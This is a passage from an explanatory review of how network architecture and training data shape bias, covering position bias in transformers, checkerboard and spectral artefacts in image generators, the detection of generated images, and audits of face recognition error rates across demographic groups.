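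The order of the positions by influence matched the theory almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, though almost any steadily falling curve would score about as well. The distance between the predicted and measured curves, which takes their shape into account, was small, at 0.02.

Removing RoPE, the model's method of encoding position, made almost no difference. RoPE rotates the numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Before training, these numbers are random, and rotating them leaves them equally random, so RoPE cannot favour any position on average. This counts against the idea that RoPE creates the whole U-shaped bias, but RoPE could still contribute to it after training, when the numbers are no longer random.

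The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B kept the overall U shape. Averaged over 200 texts, the most influential position had about 1,000 times as much influence as the least influential one, compared with about 100 times before training. Training also spread the spike at the last token over the final 10 to 15% of the text. The wide right-hand side of the U, which matters for using the last document, was therefore mostly absent before training.

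In another test, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without marking the boundaries. The trained model showed spikes of influence at the boundaries, including those in the middle, and the untrained one did not. So training can direct attention to particular places in the middle, even if the average influence there stays low.

Chowdhury suggests that the optimiser has trouble correcting the weak influence of tokens in the middle because the training signal there is weaker by the same factor. This argument is incomplete because a transformer uses the same learned weights for attention at every position, so what it learns from nearby tokens can also help with distant ones. It is also trained to predict the next token at every point in the text, and a token in the middle of the whole text is near the end of the context for the predictions just after it.

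It is also unclear how much harm low influence does. Chowdhury states that the measure is not the same as accuracy in finding information. The middle of an ordinary text often has little bearing on the next word, so a good model would give it little influence on average. The model would be failing if that influence stayed low even when the middle contained the answer.

### Using values from trained models

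Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, use the same ingredients but measure attention's share in trained models, separately for each layer. If *x* is the size of the numbers that enter a layer's attention step, *u* the size of what attention adds and *y* the size of the result, they estimate the share as

λ = (*y* + *u* − *x*) / 2*y*.

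For example, an input of size 4 and an update of size 2 in the same direction give a result of size 6, so λ is 1/3. They then combine the layers as in the three-token example, but with attention weights that account for the position encoding. Some of their models use ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers the weight of distant tokens by a fixed rule. For these models, they could remove everything that depends on a text's content. For models with RoPE, they had to average the trained model's attention over many texts.

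They compared their predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. They measured error as the average distance the influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Predictions based on attention alone had an average error of 0.62, and those using a fixed share of one half had an average error of 0.60. With the measured shares, the average error fell to 0.09.

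They also strengthened or weakened the attention updates in six trained models. In all 24 comparisons, influence at the start and end changed in the predicted direction. Changing the supposed cause and observing the effect gives better evidence of causation than matching curves does.

Chowdhury objects that the approach is partly circular as evidence about architecture, because training produces the measured shares. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply, in effect, that they estimated the shares without using the influence curves they wanted to predict. That answers a charge of fitting the theory to the result, but not Chowdhury's objection. Their work explains how the parts of a trained model produce its position bias, but does not establish how much of that bias existed before training.

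They in turn point out that Chowdhury's model gives a falling curve with a single spike at the end, whereas trained models show a broad U. They also prove, under some technical assumptions, that any fixed share of attention above zero eventually gives the first token all the influence as layers are added. The third row of the table shows an early stage of this. In their theory, an encoding that favours recent tokens shifts influence towards the end, so position encoding may matter after training even though RoPE has no effect before it. Like Chowdhury, they have not connected influence to wrong answers, which they leave to future work.

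### Position bias in recent models

Recent large models lose much less accuracy than GPT-3.5 did when the answer is in the middle of the input. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents and moved the one with the answer through five positions, using 500 questions in each of four languages. Most models were still less accurate when the answer was in the middle than when it was near either end. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but by only 2.1 to 2.7 points for the four largest, which included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions per position, chance could account for part of such a small difference. The two DeepSeek models had gaps of more than 6 points in Arabic. Their accuracy varied less with position when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

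These models still use causal masking and residual connections, so the two features do not determine how much accuracy a model loses. Under Chowdhury's theory, adding layers should weaken the middle further, but larger models, which tend to have more layers, generally lost less accuracy.

Other tests still find large losses in accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a long text. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed the accuracy of three of the four newest models they tested by no more than 6 points, even in texts of 64,000 tokens. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on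 the model and text length.

The failure depends heavily on the surrounding text, which a bias due to position alone should not do. In five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems placed in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Most of these models lost almost no accuracy when the surrounding text was ordinary prose. A list of unanswered problems also makes it less obvious which one the model should solve, and Zhang and colleagues accept that distraction may describe the failure as well as position does.

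The effect of position also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026) tested how models handle long documents in several languages. Accuracy on some tasks was lowest in the middle, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. The paper suggests that the models may have relied on shallow clues such as repeated words, so the peak may not reflect good understanding.

Dream-7B is a diffusion language model without causal masking. It fills in many tokens of its response over several rounds, and each token can see those before and after it. In tests for *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), it always found the answer in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, wherever the answer was. In longer texts it did better the closer the answer was to the response, and the start had no advantage. This fits the idea that causal masking favours the start. But Dream-7B also learns differently from ordinary language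 models, so the comparison does not isolate the mask's effect.

### Random networks and photographs of faces

Testing an untrained face recognition network requires photographs, which makes the result harder to interpret. In face identification, a network called a feature extractor turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The system then searches a gallery of known people for the photograph with the most similar list. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) tested untrained extractors on photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. Their balanced test set had 406 men and 406 women, with equal numbers of images.

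Researchers tested two kinds of network, with ten random starts. Both identified men more accurately than women when the test set was balanced. The researchers also varied the proportion of men's photographs. Accuracy was higher for men when they made up 80% of the images than for women when women made up 80%, so group size did not explain the gap.

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, take this as a sign that such biases are "baked in to the architectures already". They add that untrained models show bias in the same ways and to the same extent as trained ones. In the earlier paper, Dooley and his co-authors conclude more cautiously that there must be sources of bias beyond the imbalances they studied, and they call for more work on those sources.

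The disagreement is about what to expect from an untrained network. Cherepanova and colleagues had expected equal accuracy for men and women on a test set with equal numbers of each. That would follow if the photographs of both groups were equally easy to match, but balancing the numbers does not ensure that they are.

Suppose that each photograph is a single number, and that an untrained network multiplies it by a random weight. One man has photographs with values 50 and 51, and another has 60 and 61. One woman has 10 and 14, and another has 12 and 16. Multiplying by any nonzero weight scales all the distances equally, so every photograph keeps its nearest neighbours. Each man's photographs are closest to each other, while each woman's are closest to one of the other woman's. A system that matches each photograph to its nearest neighbour therefore identifies every man correctly and every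 woman wrongly, and this gap comes entirely from the photographs.

Real photographs of men and women differ in ways that affect matching. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, found that facial hair makes different men look less alike on average, which helps a system tell them apart. When they balanced the test images for how much hair covered the face, the gap between men and women largely disappeared. This held for two recognition systems and for images of both white and African-American people.

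Face recognition systems fail to match two photographs of the same woman more often than two of the same man. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, looked at how much of the face is visible. According to the review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), they used a program to label each part of an image and counted skin, eyebrows, eyes, ears, nose and mouth as face, but not hair or neck. Choosing images with equal amounts of visible face reduced the difference between women and men. When they also balanced the images for make-up, women had the lower rate of missed matches.

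Both experiments measured how well trained systems judge pairs of photographs, so they do not establish what happened in the untrained extractors. They show that photographs of women can be harder to match even when a test set has equal numbers of men and women. Matching the same photographs by their raw pixels, with no network, would be one way to separate the effect of the photographs from that of the network's design. If men were still easier to identify, the photographs would be enough to produce a gap. If the gap then changed from one untrained architecture to another, the design would also be contributing. The two networks that Cherepanova and colleagues tried both favoured men, which is compatible with either explanation.

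Whether untrained and trained models are biased to the same extent depends on how bias is measured. One network in the earlier paper, trained on equal numbers of men and women, identified 96.1% of men's photographs and 94.0% of women's. The gap was 2.1 percentage points, and the error rate for women was about 1.5 times the rate for men. If an untrained network identified 12% of men's photographs and 10% of women's, the gap in points would be almost the same, but the error rate for women would be only about 1.02 times the rate for men. Cherepanova and colleagues plot the results for untrained networks without giving exact figures, and they do not state that the extent is the same. Dooley and colleagues have other evidence for the role of architecture, since they also trained 29 architectures on the same photographs.

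### What training does to the pattern

A pattern in an untrained network may disappear, stay about the same or grow during training, and researchers can find out which only by measuring it again as training proceeds. Chowdhury trained a new copy of Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps on 50 documents and measured influence on ten other documents along the way. Sharp spikes at particular tokens appeared within about 50 steps, but the influence of the middle fell further behind that of the last token. A run this short is weak evidence about full training, which involves billions of tokens, although the finished model shows larger differences in the same direction.

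Training can also weaken a network's initial bias, as it did with the smoother starting kernels of Aitken and colleagues, or reverse it. In face identification, every network that Cherepanova and colleagues trained only on photographs of women identified women more accurately than men.

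## Replacing the upsampling layer in image generators

A pattern in an untrained network may not persist after training, so a stronger test is to replace the suspected layer, train the original and modified networks on the same images, and compare their output. If the pattern disappears when the layer is replaced, the training images alone cannot explain it.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* reports this test for the three GAN generators whose untrained images Odena and colleagues had also examined. After training, the generator with transposed convolution in its last two layers left patterns that repeated every two and every four points. The one with transposed convolution only in its last layer left just the two-point pattern, and the one that resized by interpolation in every layer left none. These periods match the arithmetic, since the last layer doubles the spacing of any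 repeating pattern it receives.

The same replacement worked in style transfer, where a network redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. These networks are not GANs, so the checkerboard does not depend on training against a discriminator. Odena and colleagues published sample pictures for both tests but no measurements. They got their best results with nearest-neighbour enlargement and struggled with bilinear interpolation, which fills in new points with weighted averages of their neighbours. They suspected the difference might reflect the settings of their own models.

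Replacing the upsampling layer does not help when the pattern comes from the training signal, as it did when Odena and colleagues tested a discriminator with stride 2. DeepDream, a program that alters a picture step by step to strengthen a recognition network's response to it, produces such patterns without any generator. Odena and colleagues found severe artefacts when DeepDream kept the network in one position, and weaker ones when it moved the network at each step, so that the uneven gradients partly cancelled out. The problem has since appeared in a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *Diffusion Model with Perceptual Loss* (2024) traces a grid in the model's pictures to the loss network, which shrinks images with convolutions of kernel size 3 and stride 2.

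### Clean to the eye but not in the spectrum

By 2020 several leading GANs, including ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN, resized the image first and then convolved, and their pictures no longer had an obvious checkerboard. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, looked for traces in the frequency spectrum instead. They computed spectra with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. They then averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each source, which evens out the content of individual pictures and leaves whatever they share.

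StyleGAN's faces had stronger fine detail than its training photographs and a grid-like pattern in their spectrum. Frank and colleagues then compared four generators from a competition to produce pictures of dogs. One used transposed convolution and the other three resized before convolving, but the spectra of all four generators' images differed visibly from those of real dog photographs.

Those generators differ in many ways besides upsampling. To isolate that step, the researchers trained StyleGAN three times on the same photographs of bedrooms. The first version copied the nearest value into each new point. The other two also smoothed the result, one with StyleGAN's usual weights of 1, 2, 1 and the other with 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on either the pixels or the spectrum to separate generated images from photographs, a task where guessing would be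 right half the time.

The table lists their results alongside a calculation for a wave at a quarter of the highest frequency and its unwanted copy at three quarters.

| Upsampling method | Wave kept | Copy let through | Accuracy from pixels | Accuracy from spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 92% | 38% | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| With 1, 2, 1 | 79% | 6% | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| With 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 67% | 1% | 52.6% | 84.2% |

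Heavier smoothing made the images harder to recognise as generated, which is good evidence that the upsampling step contributes to the traces, though smoothing also weakens genuine detail. The last drop in the table is surprisingly small, given that almost none of the copy gets through. The classifier's largest weights still formed a grid, and a small convolutional network distinguished all three sets of images from photographs without error. On StyleGAN's larger face pictures, which go through more upsampling steps, even the linear classifier scored 100% from the spectrum.

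Frank and colleagues concluded that the problem was structural, because every GAN has to turn a small set of numbers into a large picture. They tried to remove it during training, first by penalizing errors in the spectrum and then by adding a second discriminator that examined the spectrum. Each attempt either had no effect or made training collapse.

### Changing only the last step

Others had described the excess of fine detail as a failing of convolutional generators in general. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, looked for counterexamples to this claim. They reasoned that the last upsampling step had to be directly responsible for the highest frequencies. A row of 64 points can hold a wave of at most 32 cycles, so the finest waves in a picture 128 points wide cannot exist until the last step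 doubles the width from 64 points.

The experiment used three GANs with the same layout but different loss functions, trained on small pictures of celebrities. Only the last upsampling step varied. It enlarged the image by inserting zeros, copying the nearest value or interpolating, and was followed by one or three convolutions with kernels of size 3, 5 or 7. The versions that inserted zeros were a check on whether the new kernels made the difference, rather than the new way of enlarging.

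All 15 networks that inserted zeros, including the three unaltered ones, produced the wrong amount of fine detail. Of the 24 that copied or interpolated values instead, 22 closely matched the curve for real photographs. Larger kernels and extra convolutions did not correct the detail in the zero-inserting networks, although in principle these networks could have learnt to suppress the spectral copies. Image-quality scores were similar across all the networks. The result also held for bedroom photographs and for a network that reconstructed larger pictures of faces.

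A single generator that matches real photographs is enough to refute the claim that no convolutional generator can. It does not show that the same replacement always works, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues say that they do not claim this. In StarGAN, which changes features such as hair colour in photographs of faces, bilinear interpolation removed the discrepancy but nearest-neighbour enlargement did not. Odena and colleagues had found nearest-neighbour enlargement easier, and neither team explains the difference.

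The experiments also help show which change corrected the spectrum of GAN faces in the work of Durall and colleagues, who had changed the layers and the loss together. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that Durall's published code enlarged the picture by nearest neighbour before its three 5×5 convolutions. In two of the three GANs they tested, those layers matched the spectrum of real images without the extra loss term. They add that the term, as coded, gave the generator no gradient for the spectrum and only rescaled the rest of the loss.

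Their result is compatible with the grid that Frank and colleagues saw, because a curve that combines all directions, like the one Durall and colleagues used, can match that of real images even if a grid remains. The general excess of fine detail is therefore avoidable, but more localised traces may remain. A detector that had learnt to rely on the excess from the unaltered GANs missed nearly all the images from most of the altered ones, because it had learnt to recognise only one kind of layer.

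### Decoders in latent diffusion models

Diffusion models have since become the dominant kind of image generator. Many, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a small grid of numbers and then use a decoder to enlarge it into an image. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together to compress images and restore them.

A latent diffusion model's decoder leaves traces much as a GAN's upsampling layers do. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) examined pictures from three such models after filtering out the visible content. Two of the models had decoders that enlarged the grid fourfold, and their pictures contained a pattern that repeated every four points. The third model's decoder enlarged the grid eightfold, and its pattern repeated every eight points. Each model had been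 trained on different photographs, yet the first two produced patterns with the same period, which suggests that the training data didn't cause the difference.

When a latent diffusion program edits one area of a photograph, the spectrum of the rest changes too, because the autoencoder encodes and decodes the whole picture. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) attribute 97% of that change to the autoencoder and less than 2% to the network that removes noise. One detector labelled 91% of real photographs as fake after they had only passed through the autoencoder. The change is mainly a loss of fine detail, such as camera noise, which the small grid has no room to store. These figures describe areas the program was supposed to leave alone, so the noise-removing network may contribute more to newly generated content.

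A decoder's nonlinear functions also affect the spectrum. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* reports that removing them from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder almost eliminated the small rise at the very end of the spectrum, while substituting two other common functions made it stronger. Nonlinear functions can add finer detail. For example, squaring cos(*x*) gives ½ + ½ cos(2*x*), which contains a wave twice as fine. The rise was much weaker with random weights than with trained ones, so unlike the checkerboard, it depends heavily on training.

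### Patch grids in transformers

Some newer generators remove noise with a transformer, which cuts the small grid into square patches and treats each patch as a token. This can add its own pattern. *One Diffusion Step to Real-World Super-Resolution via Flow Trajectory Distillation* (2025) describes periodic artefacts in a transformer that sharpens photographs in a single step, and links them to tokens that are too similar. *Spectral and Trajectory Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Super-Resolution* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports artefacts in one-step pictures from both a transformer and a U-Net, the older convolutional design, but the transformer's grid pattern was more severe.

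The period of the grid pattern equals the width of a patch times the decoder's enlargement factor. In the system described in *OP4KSR* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each token covers 2×2 places in the small grid and the decoder enlarges 16-fold, so the pattern repeats every 32 pixels. The period alone does not show whether the transformer or the decoder causes the pattern, so Deng and colleagues inspected the small grid before and after the transformer. They found that it was smooth before and uneven after, which means the pattern was already present before decoding.

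The paper attributes the grid partly to the position encoding, RoPE. RoPE rotates 28 pairs of numbers, and the rotation angle of pair *i* (numbered 0 to 27) differs between neighbouring tokens by θ^(−*i*/28) radians. At the usual θ of 10,000, only 8 of the 28 differences exceed 5 degrees, so neighbouring tokens have almost the same position code. In a flat area such as a lake or a face, their content is almost the same too. The four places inside a token also share one position code, and any unevenness among them then repeats from token to token. Lowering θ to 100 raises the number of differences above 5 degrees to 15. This change weakened the grid, and a loss term that penalises repetition missing from the real picture suppressed most of what remained.

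Both teams think that the usual series of steps corrects many of these errors, so their findings are little guide to how transformers behave when they generate a picture in the normal way. But patches can leave a grid even when a model doesn't take this shortcut. *Walrus* (2025), which presents a transformer for simulating physical systems such as fluids, proves that cutting a signal into patches with a strided convolution and rebuilding it with a transposed one creates unwanted frequencies, even if nothing alters the signal in between. The model feeds each prediction back in as its next input, so the pattern builds up. To counter this, *Walrus* uses a method similar to DeepDream's, randomly shifting the input before each step and reversing the shift afterwards.

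*Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) reports that a weather model with patches four points wide produced a pattern that repeated every four points. Random shifts weakened the pattern but did not prevent it in either of two transformer designs. Estimating the pattern and subtracting it also left some behind, because its strength varied from place to place. The developers finally removed it by changing the decoder.

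### Grids learnt from JPEG files

Training images can also cause a regular grid in a generator's output. JPEG compresses each 8×8 block of pixels separately, which can leave faint edges every eight pixels. Corvi and colleagues found this grid in bedroom pictures generated by two diffusion models. The training photographs were all JPEGs compressed at quality setting 75. Models of the same two kinds did not produce the grid when trained on ImageNet, a more varied collection in which the JPEG traces were barely visible.

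Here the type of model stayed the same and the photographs changed, the reverse of the layer replacements. The period of a pattern is weak evidence about its cause, because a decoder that enlarges eightfold also leaves a period of eight. One of the two models, ADM, has no such decoder, so the photographs are the more likely source.

Training can exaggerate the fault. In *Rethinking Image Super-Resolution from Training Data Perspectives* (2024), researchers trained an image-enlarging program on one collection of pictures saved at several JPEG qualities. When the training files were saved at qualities of 50 and 75, the program produced strong stripes or checkerboards, which looked worse than the marks left by compressing the same picture directly as a JPEG. The compressed files started the problem, though the researchers suggest a better architecture might cope with them.

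### Recognising generated images now

Fine traces identify a generator well only if the picture is unaltered. Websites routinely resize and compress uploads, and Corvi and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression could hide Stable Diffusion's pattern completely. *CO-SPY* (2025) compares the average spectra of 500 photographs and 500 generated images, and reports that compression removed much of the difference in fine detail.

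Frank and colleagues tested how JPEG compression affected a classifier that decided whether a picture was a photograph or came from one of four GANs. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 71.9% when about half the test images were compressed. If its accuracy on the uncompressed half was unchanged, it classified only about 44% of the compressed images correctly. Training on a similar mixture of compressed and uncompressed images raised overall accuracy to 94.8%.

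A detector can also learn the wrong features because of compression in its training set. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on JPEG-compressed photographs and reconstructions made before the compression. It learnt to sort images by their compression marks. High accuracy on a test set with the same fault would not measure its ability to recognise generated images.

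Some recent detectors depend less on fine detail. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) added a simple classifier to large networks that had already learnt general features of images, and trained the classifier on pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion. They tested the detectors on ten generators using AUC, the chance that a random generated image gets a higher "fake" score than a random photograph. The best of these detectors averaged 98.8%, with a low of 92.2% on Adobe's Firefly. It stayed fairly accurate after resizing and JPEG compression, but missed more generated images after strong blurring or added noise.

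This detector hardly reacts to the decoder. It recognised 97.9% of real photographs as real, and 95.5% after they had passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. It also scored close to 100% on PixelDiT, which has no autoencoder. Cozzolino and colleagues compared photographs with nearly identical regenerated versions and found that such detectors rely mainly on coarse and medium-sized patterns. They made that comparison only with Stable Diffusion, and have not yet traced these patterns to any component of the generator.

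## Audits of face recognition systems in use

Companies rarely reveal the architecture, weights or training photographs of commercial face software, so outsiders cannot replace a single layer and retrain the model, as researchers often can with image generators. To audit the software instead, they collect photographs, label each one with the right answer and the person's group, run the finished software on them and compare its error rates between groups.

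### Gender Shades

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It began with two existing collections of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could score well on either while misclassifying many darker-skinned people.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. The researchers called the first three grades lighter and the last three darker. They labelled people as women or men by name, title and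 appearance, since the products returned only those two labels.

In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, classified faces by gender. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
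| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Face++ did about equally well on darker and lighter men, but its error rate for darker women was almost six times the rate for lighter women. The overall rates don't show how concentrated the errors were, and comparing people by skin colour alone would also have hidden part of the pattern.

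Differences between the countries' photographs are unlikely to explain the higher error rate for darker-skinned women. The European portraits tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison with only the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality and included 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, so the true error rate for that group could have been as high as about 10% without producing any errors in the sample, but that is still below 23.8%. The camera could still have contributed, because default settings often expose light skin better than dark skin.

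Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the errors might come from differences that go together with skin colour, rather than from skin colour itself. These could be face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman or a man, that were rarer in the training data. The researchers could not check this because none of the three companies disclosed its training data in its documentation.

### The companies' new versions

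Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft, Face++ and IBM had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5%.

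The products later made fewer errors on the same test photographs, so the photographs had not made the earlier errors unavoidable. The companies did not have the original test set, but *Gender Shades* contained enough information to rebuild it. If they tuned their products to those photographs, some of the improvement might not carry over to others.

The second audit could not show which change to the software had helped. IBM said publicly that AI systems are only as effective as their training data, and Microsoft made similar statements. Neither company made clear what its new training set contained or what else it had changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) attributes Microsoft's improvement to balancing its datasets. That may be right, but a new version of the software can also have a new architecture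 or loss function.

Error rates also depend on which answers a company counts. On its own version of the test, IBM counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women. The outside audit found 17.0%.

### False positives and false negatives

*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses gender, not software that identifies people. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger audit of face recognition software, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. An algorithm here is a complete recognition program, including its trained network. The photographs came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.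 Developers submitted prototypes, which were not necessarily the versions that customers used.

A recognition program scores how similar two faces are and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. For a threshold *T*, the two error rates are

false match rate = (pairs of different people scoring *T* or more) / (all pairs of different people)

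false non-match rate = (pairs of the same person scoring below *T*) / (all pairs of the same person).

Suppose four pairs of different people in one group score 60, 65, 70 and 75, and four pairs in another group score 70, 75, 80 and 85. At a threshold of 80, none of the pairs in the first group match falsely, but half of those in the second group do. A threshold of 90 would remove these errors but reject more genuine matches in both groups.

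An auditor who instead used a threshold of 80 for the first group and 90 for the second would find no gap in false positives. But most operators use one threshold for everyone, so the gap would remain in practice. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for hiding differences by fixing the false positive rate instead of the threshold.

### What NIST found in 2019

False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration application photographs, false positive rates were generally highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. For most algorithms, false positive rates were two to five times as high for women as for men.

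When comparing people of the same sex and country, one of the more accurate algorithms, from Imperial College London, falsely matched about 1 in 22,000 pairs of Poles but 1 in 420 pairs of Vietnamese. The choice of pairs matters because an impostor is likely to use the documents of someone similar. Within each country, the false match rate was more than ten times as high for pairs of the same sex and age group as for random pairs, which earlier tests usually used.

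Image quality mainly affects false negatives. NIST's page of current results, *FRTE Demographics*, gives the example of a camera that underexposes dark-skinned people. The picture loses detail, so it looks less like a good photograph of the same person. A camera at the wrong height can have a similar effect on very tall or short people, because it photographs them at an angle.

The 2019 results fit this explanation. In mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues link the difference to image quality but add that the time between two mugshots of the same person may also have affected the result. Poor photographs are much less likely to explain the gaps in false positives, which also appeared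 in high-quality portraits.

The algorithms differed widely, with false negative rates ranging from below 0.5% to above 10%. Several algorithms for searching a database had no detectable gap in false positives, including some from the French company Idemia and one from the Japanese company NEC that was, on many measures, the most accurate NIST had tested. Grother and colleagues declined to average results across algorithms because they considered it like averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

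The auditors could sometimes rule out an explanation without finding the right one. Almost every algorithm had its highest false positive rate for pairs of Somalis. Most Somali women in the photographs wore a head covering that left only the face visible, which might make it harder for the software to distinguish them, but rates were also high for Somali men, who almost never wore headwear. The auditors also considered whether some people appeared in the records under two identities, so that correct matches counted as errors. They rejected this because false positives were also common between Somalis and Ethiopians, and one person's two identities would be unlikely to list different countries.

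### Current figures

NIST's demographic tables from March 2025 divide people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. In its 2026 analysis of these tables, the Federation of American Scientists found that the most accurate algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Before rounding, the second rate was 358 times the first.

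That ratio compares the two most extreme of the 50 groups, so chance errors in small groups can inflate it. Averages over broader groups are more reliable. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Even these figures may partly reflect differences between countries in their cameras or in the accuracy of their records. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company finds differences of only about 1.5 times between racial groups.

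Overall accuracy has improved greatly. In March 2026 the best algorithm for comparing two mugshots missed about 1 genuine match in 500, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million pairs. Image quality still makes a large difference. The best algorithm for searching mugshots missed about 1 genuine match in 30 when it compared pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs.

Some companies that submitted several versions to NIST reduced the ratio of error rates between groups within two or three years. Others did not, and in some cases the ratio grew while overall accuracy improved. The Federation of American Scientists takes the reductions as a sign that model design can reduce bias. But the companies may also have changed their training photographs between versions, so this evidence has the same weakness as Microsoft's improvement on *Gender Shades*.

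NIST's tests also leave out the databases that customers search. Suppose a police database holds 800,000 people from one group and 200,000 from another. The algorithm has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching any two people from the same group, and it never matches people from different groups. A search for someone who is not in the database will produce an average of 0.8 false matches if that person belongs to the larger group and 0.2 if they belong to the smaller one. Since the false match rate is the same within both groups, the difference comes entirely from the makeup of the database.

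How people use the software matters too. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken matches, mostly of Black people. In many of these cases, investigators had also followed questionable procedures, such as relying on a poor image or steering a witness towards the suspect.

### The case for training data

In NIST's 2019 tests, algorithms from several Chinese developers, including Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision, did not have the usual high false positive rates for East Asians. People cite this finding more often than any other from the tests as evidence about the causes of bias. For Chinese men aged 35 to 50, Yitu's algorithm falsely matched about 3 pairs in 100,000, the rate NIST had aimed for when it set each algorithm's threshold on American mugshots. The algorithm from Imperial College London falsely matched about 100 in 100,000.

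A likely reason is that Chinese developers train on more Chinese faces. Yitu told a 2017 meeting in London that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. In NIST's press release, Grother called the results for algorithms developed in Asia "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes".

The strongest reason to suspect the training data is that the advantage is greatest for faces from the developer's own region. A better architecture might reduce errors for everyone, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce them more for local faces. Design could still contribute indirectly, because developers choose architectures and settings by testing them on the photographs they have. A company that tests mostly on Chinese faces may choose a design that suits those faces.

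Other results fit the explanation less well. Algorithms from the Chinese developers SenseTime and Deepglint had the usual high false match rates for East Asians, and the few from India and Bangladesh did no better on South Asian faces. These developers may have trained mostly on photographs of people from elsewhere, but NIST did not have their training data. Yitu's algorithm also did comparatively well on West Africans, though its false match rate for Somali men was still about 1 in 400. A large collection of Chinese photographs does not obviously explain the West African result.

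Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ in *Gender Shades* partly to see whether a Chinese product would behave differently. Their test set included no members of East Asian parliaments, so the study could not show whether Face++ did better on faces from its home region.

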